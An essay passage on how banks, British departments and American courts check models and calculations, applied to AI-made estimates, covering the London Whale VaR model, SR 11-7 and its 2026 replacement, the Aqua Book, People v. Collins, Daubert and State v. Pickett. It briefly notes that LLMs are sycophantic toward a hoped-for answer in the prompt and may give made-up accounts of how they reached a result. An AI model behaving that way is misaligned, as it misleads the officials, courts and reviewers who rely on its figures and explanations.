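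Given a model's input and output files, an LLM could now write a program in minutes to run Keepin's test, which checks whether the model mostly returns what its builders put in. Häfele and Rogner's best defence was that experts had worked hard on the inputs. An AI system that builds an energy model may fill in hundreds of costs and limits by itself. Nobody can then offer that defence unless each value has a source. A reviewer who finds that the outputs mostly repeat the inputs should next ask who chose the inputs.

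For a project like the Delaware channel, an agency might ask one AI model to write the analysis and three copies of the same model to review it. That would be a more extreme version of the Corps's mistake, because the copies would tend to overlook the same errors. But if a system can rerun the whole analysis overnight with this year's shipping figures, the agency has no good reason to defend ten-year-old ones.

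Feynman could ask the shuttle's engineers for their own estimates, which differed from their managers' by a factor of a thousand. When an AI system writes a model, there may be no such engineers to ask. Asking the system for the same estimate a hundred times would test only its consistency. Comparing the estimate with the flight records of earlier rockets would still work, because that check doesn't depend on who made the estimate.

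In the West Coast case, Laidlaw could question officials about what they had known and when. For an AI system, the equivalent evidence is the record of its instructions, its drafts and any doubts in its output. The output might well include a warning that a calculation had mixed up prices from different years, and an official might leave that warning out of the final document, as some officials in 2012 left ministers out of their discussions. An inquiry would learn of the warning only if the department had kept the record, and a losing bidder only if a court could order the department to hand it over.

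## Which standing rules help, and where do they fail?

Banks, British government departments and American courts all have rules for calculations that outsiders can't easily check. Most of these rules are older than LLMs, but several would expose faults in an AI-made estimate if people followed them. An inquiry can read an AI system's instructions and drafts only if somebody kept them.

### Independent validation at banks

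In April 2011 two American regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, told banks how to manage the models they use to approve loans, value investments and measure risk. Their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which bankers know as SR 11-7, defines a model broadly enough to include even a method that relies wholly on expert judgement, if its output is a number. The definition would therefore probably cover an LLM that scores loans from 0 to 1.

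The process has four steps:

1. The bank enters the model in an inventory, which records its purpose and the people responsible for it.
2. The builders write down the data, assumptions and limits, and test the model on extreme inputs.
3. People who did not build the model and have no stake in the verdict validate it. They examine its design and compare its output with other models and with what happened. If they find serious faults, the bank should not use the model, or should use it only under tight limits.
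4. The bank monitors the model in use and reviews it at least once a year.

The regulators called the principle behind this "effective challenge". Critics inside a bank need an incentive to look for faults, enough skill to find them and enough influence to get them fixed. The regulators also warned that users are less likely to question a result that works in their favour.

### The London Whale

Ten months later, JPMorgan Chase approved a new risk model when its traders badly needed lower figures. The traders worked for the bank's Chief Investment Office, which managed about $350 billion of spare deposits. They had bought so many credit derivatives (contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts) that others in the market nicknamed one trader the London Whale.

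The office had a limit on its value at risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose in a day. At the 95% level, losses should exceed the VaR on about 5 trading days in 100. JPMorgan calculated it by taking the previous 264 trading days and averaging the losses on the worst 33. (If losses follow a bell curve, the average of the worst eighth falls almost exactly at the 95% level.)

In January 2012 the office exceeded its limit four days in a row, according to the Yale case study *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*. The bank temporarily raised the limit, then approved a new VaR model on 30 January. The office's VaR immediately fell from $132 million to $66 million.

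The fullest account is the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). It reproduces a December 2011 email in which Javier Martin-Artajo, who oversaw the traders, planned to cut the office's risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital a bank must hold, by $13 billion. Of that cut, $7 billion was to come from changing models instead of selling anything. Patrick Hagan, an analyst who worked with the traders, built the new VaR model. He had never designed one before, and he told investigators that Martin-Artajo had pressed him to finish quickly.

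Hagan had a real case for a new model. He pointed out that the bank's losses had not exceeded the old VaR once in the previous year, when 12 or 13 such days would have been normal. If each day has a 5% chance of such a loss and the days are independent, the chance of 250 days without one is 0.95²⁵⁰, or about 1 in 370,000. Bad days tend to cluster, so the true chance was higher, but the old model probably overstated the risk in that year.

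That was a reason to expect a lower figure from a better model, but Hagan had predicted a higher one when he described his method. A VaR half the size of the old one should have surprised everyone who had read his description. Hagan said "wow" when investigators told him about the drop a year later.

The bank's Model Review Group found operational and mathematical problems. It asked for plans to fix them, but nobody set completion dates or carried the plans out. New models normally ran beside old ones for several months, but this one got only limited testing against past results. Hagan had to type data into several spreadsheets each day, which often took hours.

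Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013), citing the bank's own investigation, reported that a formula error in one of the spreadsheets lowered the VaR. According to Forensic Legibility, an anonymous case collection, the formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of its old and new values instead of their average. This halved every calculated change, because the sum of two numbers is twice their average. If a rate went from 4 to 5, the spreadsheet gave 1/9, or 11%, instead of 1/4.5, or 22%.

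The fall in VaR can't all be attributed to that formula, even though both involve a factor of two. The calculation contained other errors, and the gap between the two models later varied between 30% and 50%.

The bank also considered lowering the office's limit from $95 million to $70 million to match the new model but didn't, so the traders had room to buy more. The portfolio grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion three months later, measured by the net face value of its contracts. It lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012, and the bank went back to the old model in May of that year.

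Another measure had indicated the risk in time. The bank's central modelling group calculated that the positions held on 22 February could lose $6.3 billion in a year under extreme conditions. This was close to the actual loss, partly by luck, because the traders kept buying after February. The office's chief market risk officer told Martin-Artajo that the numbers looked "like garbage", and the traders disputed the model. Nobody had challenged the $66 million figure in this way. The regulators had described this selective scrutiny in 2011.

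JPMorgan had a nominally independent review. The reviewers were able to find the problems, but they lacked either the influence or the will to make the traders wait. Their approval then made matters worse by giving official status to a number they knew came from an unfinished process. The bank had also sent its regulator, the OCC, copies of emails about the new model, but the OCC asked no questions until after the losses.

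### The guidance that replaced it

On 17 April 2026 regulators withdrew SR 11-7 and issued the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They kept effective challenge and the comparison of forecasts with outcomes, but changed much of the rest:

| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | Particularly prone to error | Simple arithmetic in them doesn't count as a model |
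| Use before validation | When validation isn't feasible, with other controls | Also for an urgent business need, with other controls |
| Review | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
| Banks it mainly concerns | All that use models, in proportion | Those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Generative AI | Not mentioned | Outside its scope |

Although JPMorgan's VaR model ran on spreadsheets, it would still count as a model because it applied statistical theory. But a trading desk that had exceeded its limit would surely have claimed an urgent business need.

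The new guidance also states that regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. SR 11-7 was guidance too, but regulators used it to tell all banks to make sure their policies were consistent with its "supervisory expectations".

There is a decent argument for loosening validation requirements. Validation takes up scarce specialists' time and delays good models as well as bad ones. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) cites an earlier bulletin in which the OCC explained that small banks need not validate every model annually, presumably because some thought they had to. Specialists who spend less time on trivial models could spend more on important ones, but it is too early to know whether banks will use the time that way.

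The omission of generative AI is harder to defend. The guidance applies if a bank predicts loan losses with an ordinary regression, but if the bank asks an LLM for the same prediction, it has to decide for itself which controls it needs. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticises this gap. The regulators left generative AI out because it is "novel and rapidly evolving", but that is also a good reason to check it. They promised to ask the industry for information about AI, and in June they began raising the subject in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026).

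In November the OCC filled part of the gap with a framework for its own examiners, announced in OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title uses the Trump administration's name for AI. The framework sensibly makes controls stricter where an error could do more harm. For example, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts (OCC, 2026).

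Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists what examiners may look at. A bank may name an owner for each use of AI, treat prompts, outputs and logs as data it has to manage, and adapt its tests to systems that give different answers to the same question or that a supplier keeps updating. These steps are close to what an AI-made estimate needs, but they are all worded as "may", and the framework imposes no requirements on banks. A footnote says that AI helped to prepare it and that "a human" approved the content, which is a weaker assurance than naming the person who approved it.

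### A named official for every important model

The errors in the West Coast rail contract led the British government to review its other models. Sir Nicholas Macpherson, then the most senior official at the Treasury, reported in March 2013 that departments had more than 500 "business-critical" models, meaning that major decisions or large sums depended on them. He recommended that each have a single senior responsible owner. Officials sending ministers an important result were to summarise the checks done on the model and confirm that its owner was content with how they were using it.

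In 2015 the Treasury turned this into a manual, the Aqua Book, which divides the work among three roles. A commissioner sets the question and explains what decision depends on it, an analyst produces the answer, and an assurer who did not do the analysis checks it and tells the commissioner whether it is fit for purpose. The checks increase with the stakes and complexity. A colleague's review may be enough for a small calculation, while a model behind a billion-pound contract may need outside experts or an audit.

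The manual distinguishes verification from validation, which people often confuse. Verification means checking whether the model does what its designers specified, and validation means checking whether they specified the right thing. JPMorgan's spreadsheet failed verification, while the American tariff formula mostly passed verification but failed validation.

For an AI-made estimate, the most useful part would be having a responsible owner sign off. The owner has to confirm that users understand the main assumptions, and so would have to find out what an exposure score of 0.7 means before signing. The owner would also need the prompts and the exact version of the LLM, because under the Aqua Book other analysts should be able to repeat the work.

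In a January 2022 report on financial modelling, the National Audit Office found that departments followed the guidance unevenly and that many did not publish the lists of important models that Macpherson had wanted. Decision-makers still tended to rely on one best estimate without enough attention to the range around it. British officials had had a good manual for seven years by then, so the problem was mostly that departments faced few consequences for ignoring it.

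Macpherson also asked the head of each department to confirm every year that a suitable system for checking models was in place. This part of his design encourages paperwork, and a department can truthfully confirm that it has such a system while a particular model is wrong. Michael Power described this kind of reassurance when he wrote about audits of control systems.

### Asking who wanted the number

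Neither set of rules deals much with why somebody chose a particular model. Andrea Saltelli, a leading developer of sensitivity analysis, and three colleagues tried to fill this gap in 2013 with a method they called sensitivity auditing. Their paper's title, *What do I make of your Latinorum?*, alludes to an Italian novel in which a priest uses Latin to confuse a young man who wants to get married. They suspected that people sometimes use mathematics in the same way.

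An auditor following their method works through seven rules:

1. Check whether someone is using the model for show.
2. Look for hidden assumptions.
3. Check whether the authors have understated the uncertainty in the inputs to make the output look firm.
4. Find the assumptions that matter most before critics do.
5. Make the model open to inspection.
6. Ask whether it answers the right question.
7. Carry out a full sensitivity analysis.

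Ordinary sensitivity analysis appears only at the end. The earlier rules mostly concern the people who built the model and what they left out.

At JPMorgan, a sensitivity analysis could have shown which inputs drove the VaR. An audit of this broader kind would have started with who had proposed the change. The answer was in the December email, which contained a target for lower figures and an estimate of how much each new model would contribute. In a government department, the equivalent would be a minister's request for a large savings figure. An auditor would check whether the analyst received the request before producing the estimate, and whether the analyst put it in the prompt. Because LLMs are sycophantic, mentioning the hoped-for answer in the prompt is a defect in the method.

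Motives are a reason to check a model more closely, but they don't show whether it is right. The JPMorgan traders wanted lower figures, but they also had a fair argument that the old ones were too high. An auditor who dislikes a conclusion can always find a motive behind it, and the method has no scoring system that would make two auditors agree. The evidence that the method works is mainly critiques of particular models, many written by the people who developed the method. Nobody seems to have tested whether auditors who use it catch more errors than those who don't.

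### One couple in 12 million

Courts have a stronger position than most auditors, because a judge can exclude a calculation altogether. In 1964 a woman in Los Angeles had her purse stolen. Witnesses described a blonde woman with a ponytail who got into a partly yellow car driven by a Black man with a beard and a moustache. Police arrested Janet and Malcolm Collins, who more or less fitted. At the trial, the prosecutor called a mathematics instructor to explain that the probability of several independent events together is the product of their separate probabilities. The prosecutor then supplied the probabilities himself:

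| Characteristic | Assumed probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Partly yellow car | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Man with a moustache | 1 in 4 | 1 in 40 |
| Woman with a ponytail | 1 in 10 | 1 in 400 |
| Woman with blonde hair | 1 in 3 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Black man with a beard | 1 in 10 | 1 in 12,000 |
| Interracial couple in a car | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 12,000,000 |

A jury convicted Malcolm Collins, but in *People v. Collins* (1968) the California Supreme Court reversed the conviction, calling mathematics "a veritable sorcerer in our computerized society". The prosecution had multiplied six probabilities correctly but had offered no evidence for any of them.

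It had also not shown that the characteristics were independent, and some plainly weren't, since most men with beards also have moustaches. If they all do, the moustache adds nothing once we know about the beard, and the product becomes 1 in 3 million. The American reactor study later had the same problem with control rods.

Even a sound figure of 1 in 12 million would not be the chance that the Collinses were innocent. It is the chance that a randomly chosen couple would fit the description. What matters is how many other couples fit it too. Let λ (lambda) be the average number of matching couples one would expect in the area. Given that at least one exists, the chance that there is another is

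(1 − e^(−λ)·(1 + λ)) / (1 − e^(−λ))

where e is about 2.718. The court did a version of this calculation in an appendix. With 12 million couples and a probability of 1 in 12 million, λ is 1 and the formula gives 42%. So on the prosecutor's own number, there could easily have been a second couple. With 1 in 3 million, λ is 4 and the chance of another matching couple rises to 93%.

Courts still accept multiplied probabilities when there is good evidence behind them. DNA laboratories multiply the frequencies of separate genetic markers, and scientists have measured those frequencies in large samples and studied whether the markers are independent. An LLM can produce a table like the prosecutor's in seconds, with a plausible number in every row. *Collins* suggests the right response, which is to ask for the source of each number and for evidence that the rows are independent. But that decision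 came only on appeal, after the jury had accepted the calculation.

### Error rates and source code

Since 1993, American federal judges have had to screen scientific evidence before a jury hears it. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a case about whether a morning sickness drug caused birth defects, the Supreme Court listed questions a judge may consider. Can people test the theory, and have they? Has it been peer reviewed? What is its known or potential error rate, and do any standards govern its use? Do other experts in the field generally accept it?

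The question about error rates would be the hardest to answer for most AI-made estimates. Calculating an error rate requires comparing earlier estimates with outcomes, and nobody had done that for the estimate that AI would save the Civil Service £6.3 billion. A lawyer offering such a number would have to rely on peer review and general acceptance, which are easier to obtain.

Judges may also give those substitutes too much weight, because few of them have scientific training. Sophia Gatowski and colleagues surveyed 400 state judges in a study published in 2001. Most supported the screening role, but only about one in twenty showed a clear understanding of error rates or of what makes a theory testable. When a judge rules that evidence is admissible, the ruling can then impress a jury more than the judge's understanding of the evidence warrants. Some judges had also been leaving the question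 of reliability to juries, so federal rule-makers tightened the wording in 2023 to stress that the side offering an expert must show the method is more likely than not reliable.

Lawyers can't test a method without seeing how it works. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), New Jersey prosecutors wanted to use results from TrueAllele, a program that estimates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a suspect. The company that sells it treated the source code as a trade secret and offered the defence only supervised access under strict conditions. It also argued that reading the roughly 170,000 lines of code was pointless, because a reviewer covering ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years.

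The appeals court ordered the company to give the defence's experts access to its code, under an order protecting its secrets. The court recognised that such programs can contain faults that published validation studies miss. A few years earlier, an expert who had obtained the code of New York City's own DNA program found an undocumented step that dropped some of the data. The objection about the burden of review was also weaker than it seemed, because a reviewer can check the lines that matter without reading all of them.

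Access to the code, as in *Pickett*, would explain very little about an LLM, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read as instructions. The defence would learn more from the exact prompt, the model's version and settings, and permission to run it again with changes. If the supplier has withdrawn that version, the defence can't rerun the test even with a court order. Anyone who expects an opponent to challenge an estimate should therefore keep all the outputs and choose a model that will remain available.

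The reliability tests now apply to experts, so a lawyer might try to avoid them by presenting a program's output without one. In August 2025, federal rule-makers published a draft rule, Rule 707, that would let a judge admit such output only if it met the same standard as an expert's testimony. The output of simple scientific instruments would be exempt.

Public comment on the proposed rule closed in February 2026, and under the usual timetable the rule could not take effect before December 2027. Its aim is sensible, but critics worry that it would make evidence without a human witness seem normal. An opponent can cross-examine an expert about a weak assumption. An LLM can also answer questions, but its answers may be made up rather than an account of how it reached the first result.

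### Four records, and what they cost

The rules overlap a good deal in what they would demand of an AI-made estimate, though none covers everything:

| Rule | Named owner | Prompts and model version | Repeat runs | Comparison with outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR 11-7 (withdrawn) | Yes | Covered by general documentation | Covered by tests of stability | Yes |
| US bank guidance, 2026 | Generative AI excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
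| OCC framework, 2026 | Suggested | Suggested | Suggested, as part of testing | Suggested, as part of monitoring |
| Macpherson and Aqua Book | Yes | Needed so that others can repeat the work | The same | Expected where possible |
| *Daubert* | An expert witness | Only if the method's reliability depends on them | The same | Known error rate is one factor |
| *Pickett* | No | A route to obtaining them | The defence could do its own | The defence could do its own |
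| Rule 707 (proposed) | No witness needed | As under *Daubert* | As under *Daubert* | As under *Daubert* |

Naming an owner and saving prompts take almost no effort. Repeating runs takes little, and it can guard against selective reporting as well as measure consistency, provided every run is reported. Suppose an LLM's estimates of a project's savings follow a bell curve around £200 million, with a standard deviation of £30 million. An official who runs it 20 times and reports only the highest answer can expect about £256 million, without altering any figures. A duty to save and report every run would remove that temptation, but it would not reveal an error common to all 20.

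Comparing a model with outcomes may take a pilot scheme and a year of waiting. Officials are most likely to skip this step, since a file can look complete without it. LLMs make the problem worse because they can write a validation report in minutes, with a section on every topic that a regulator lists. A thick file is therefore no longer evidence that anyone worked for weeks to test the model.

The 2011 bank guidance contains a better sign of whether models are really being checked. In it, the Federal Reserve and the OCC suggested judging validators' influence by actual cases in which their work had changed a model or how a bank used it. Any department or bank could publish how many models its reviewers examined, sent back and blocked, and how many went into use with problems unresolved. JPMorgan's VaR model would have appeared in the last group. Reviewers could inflate the count with trivial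 corrections, so outsiders would need to see some of the cases as well as the totals.
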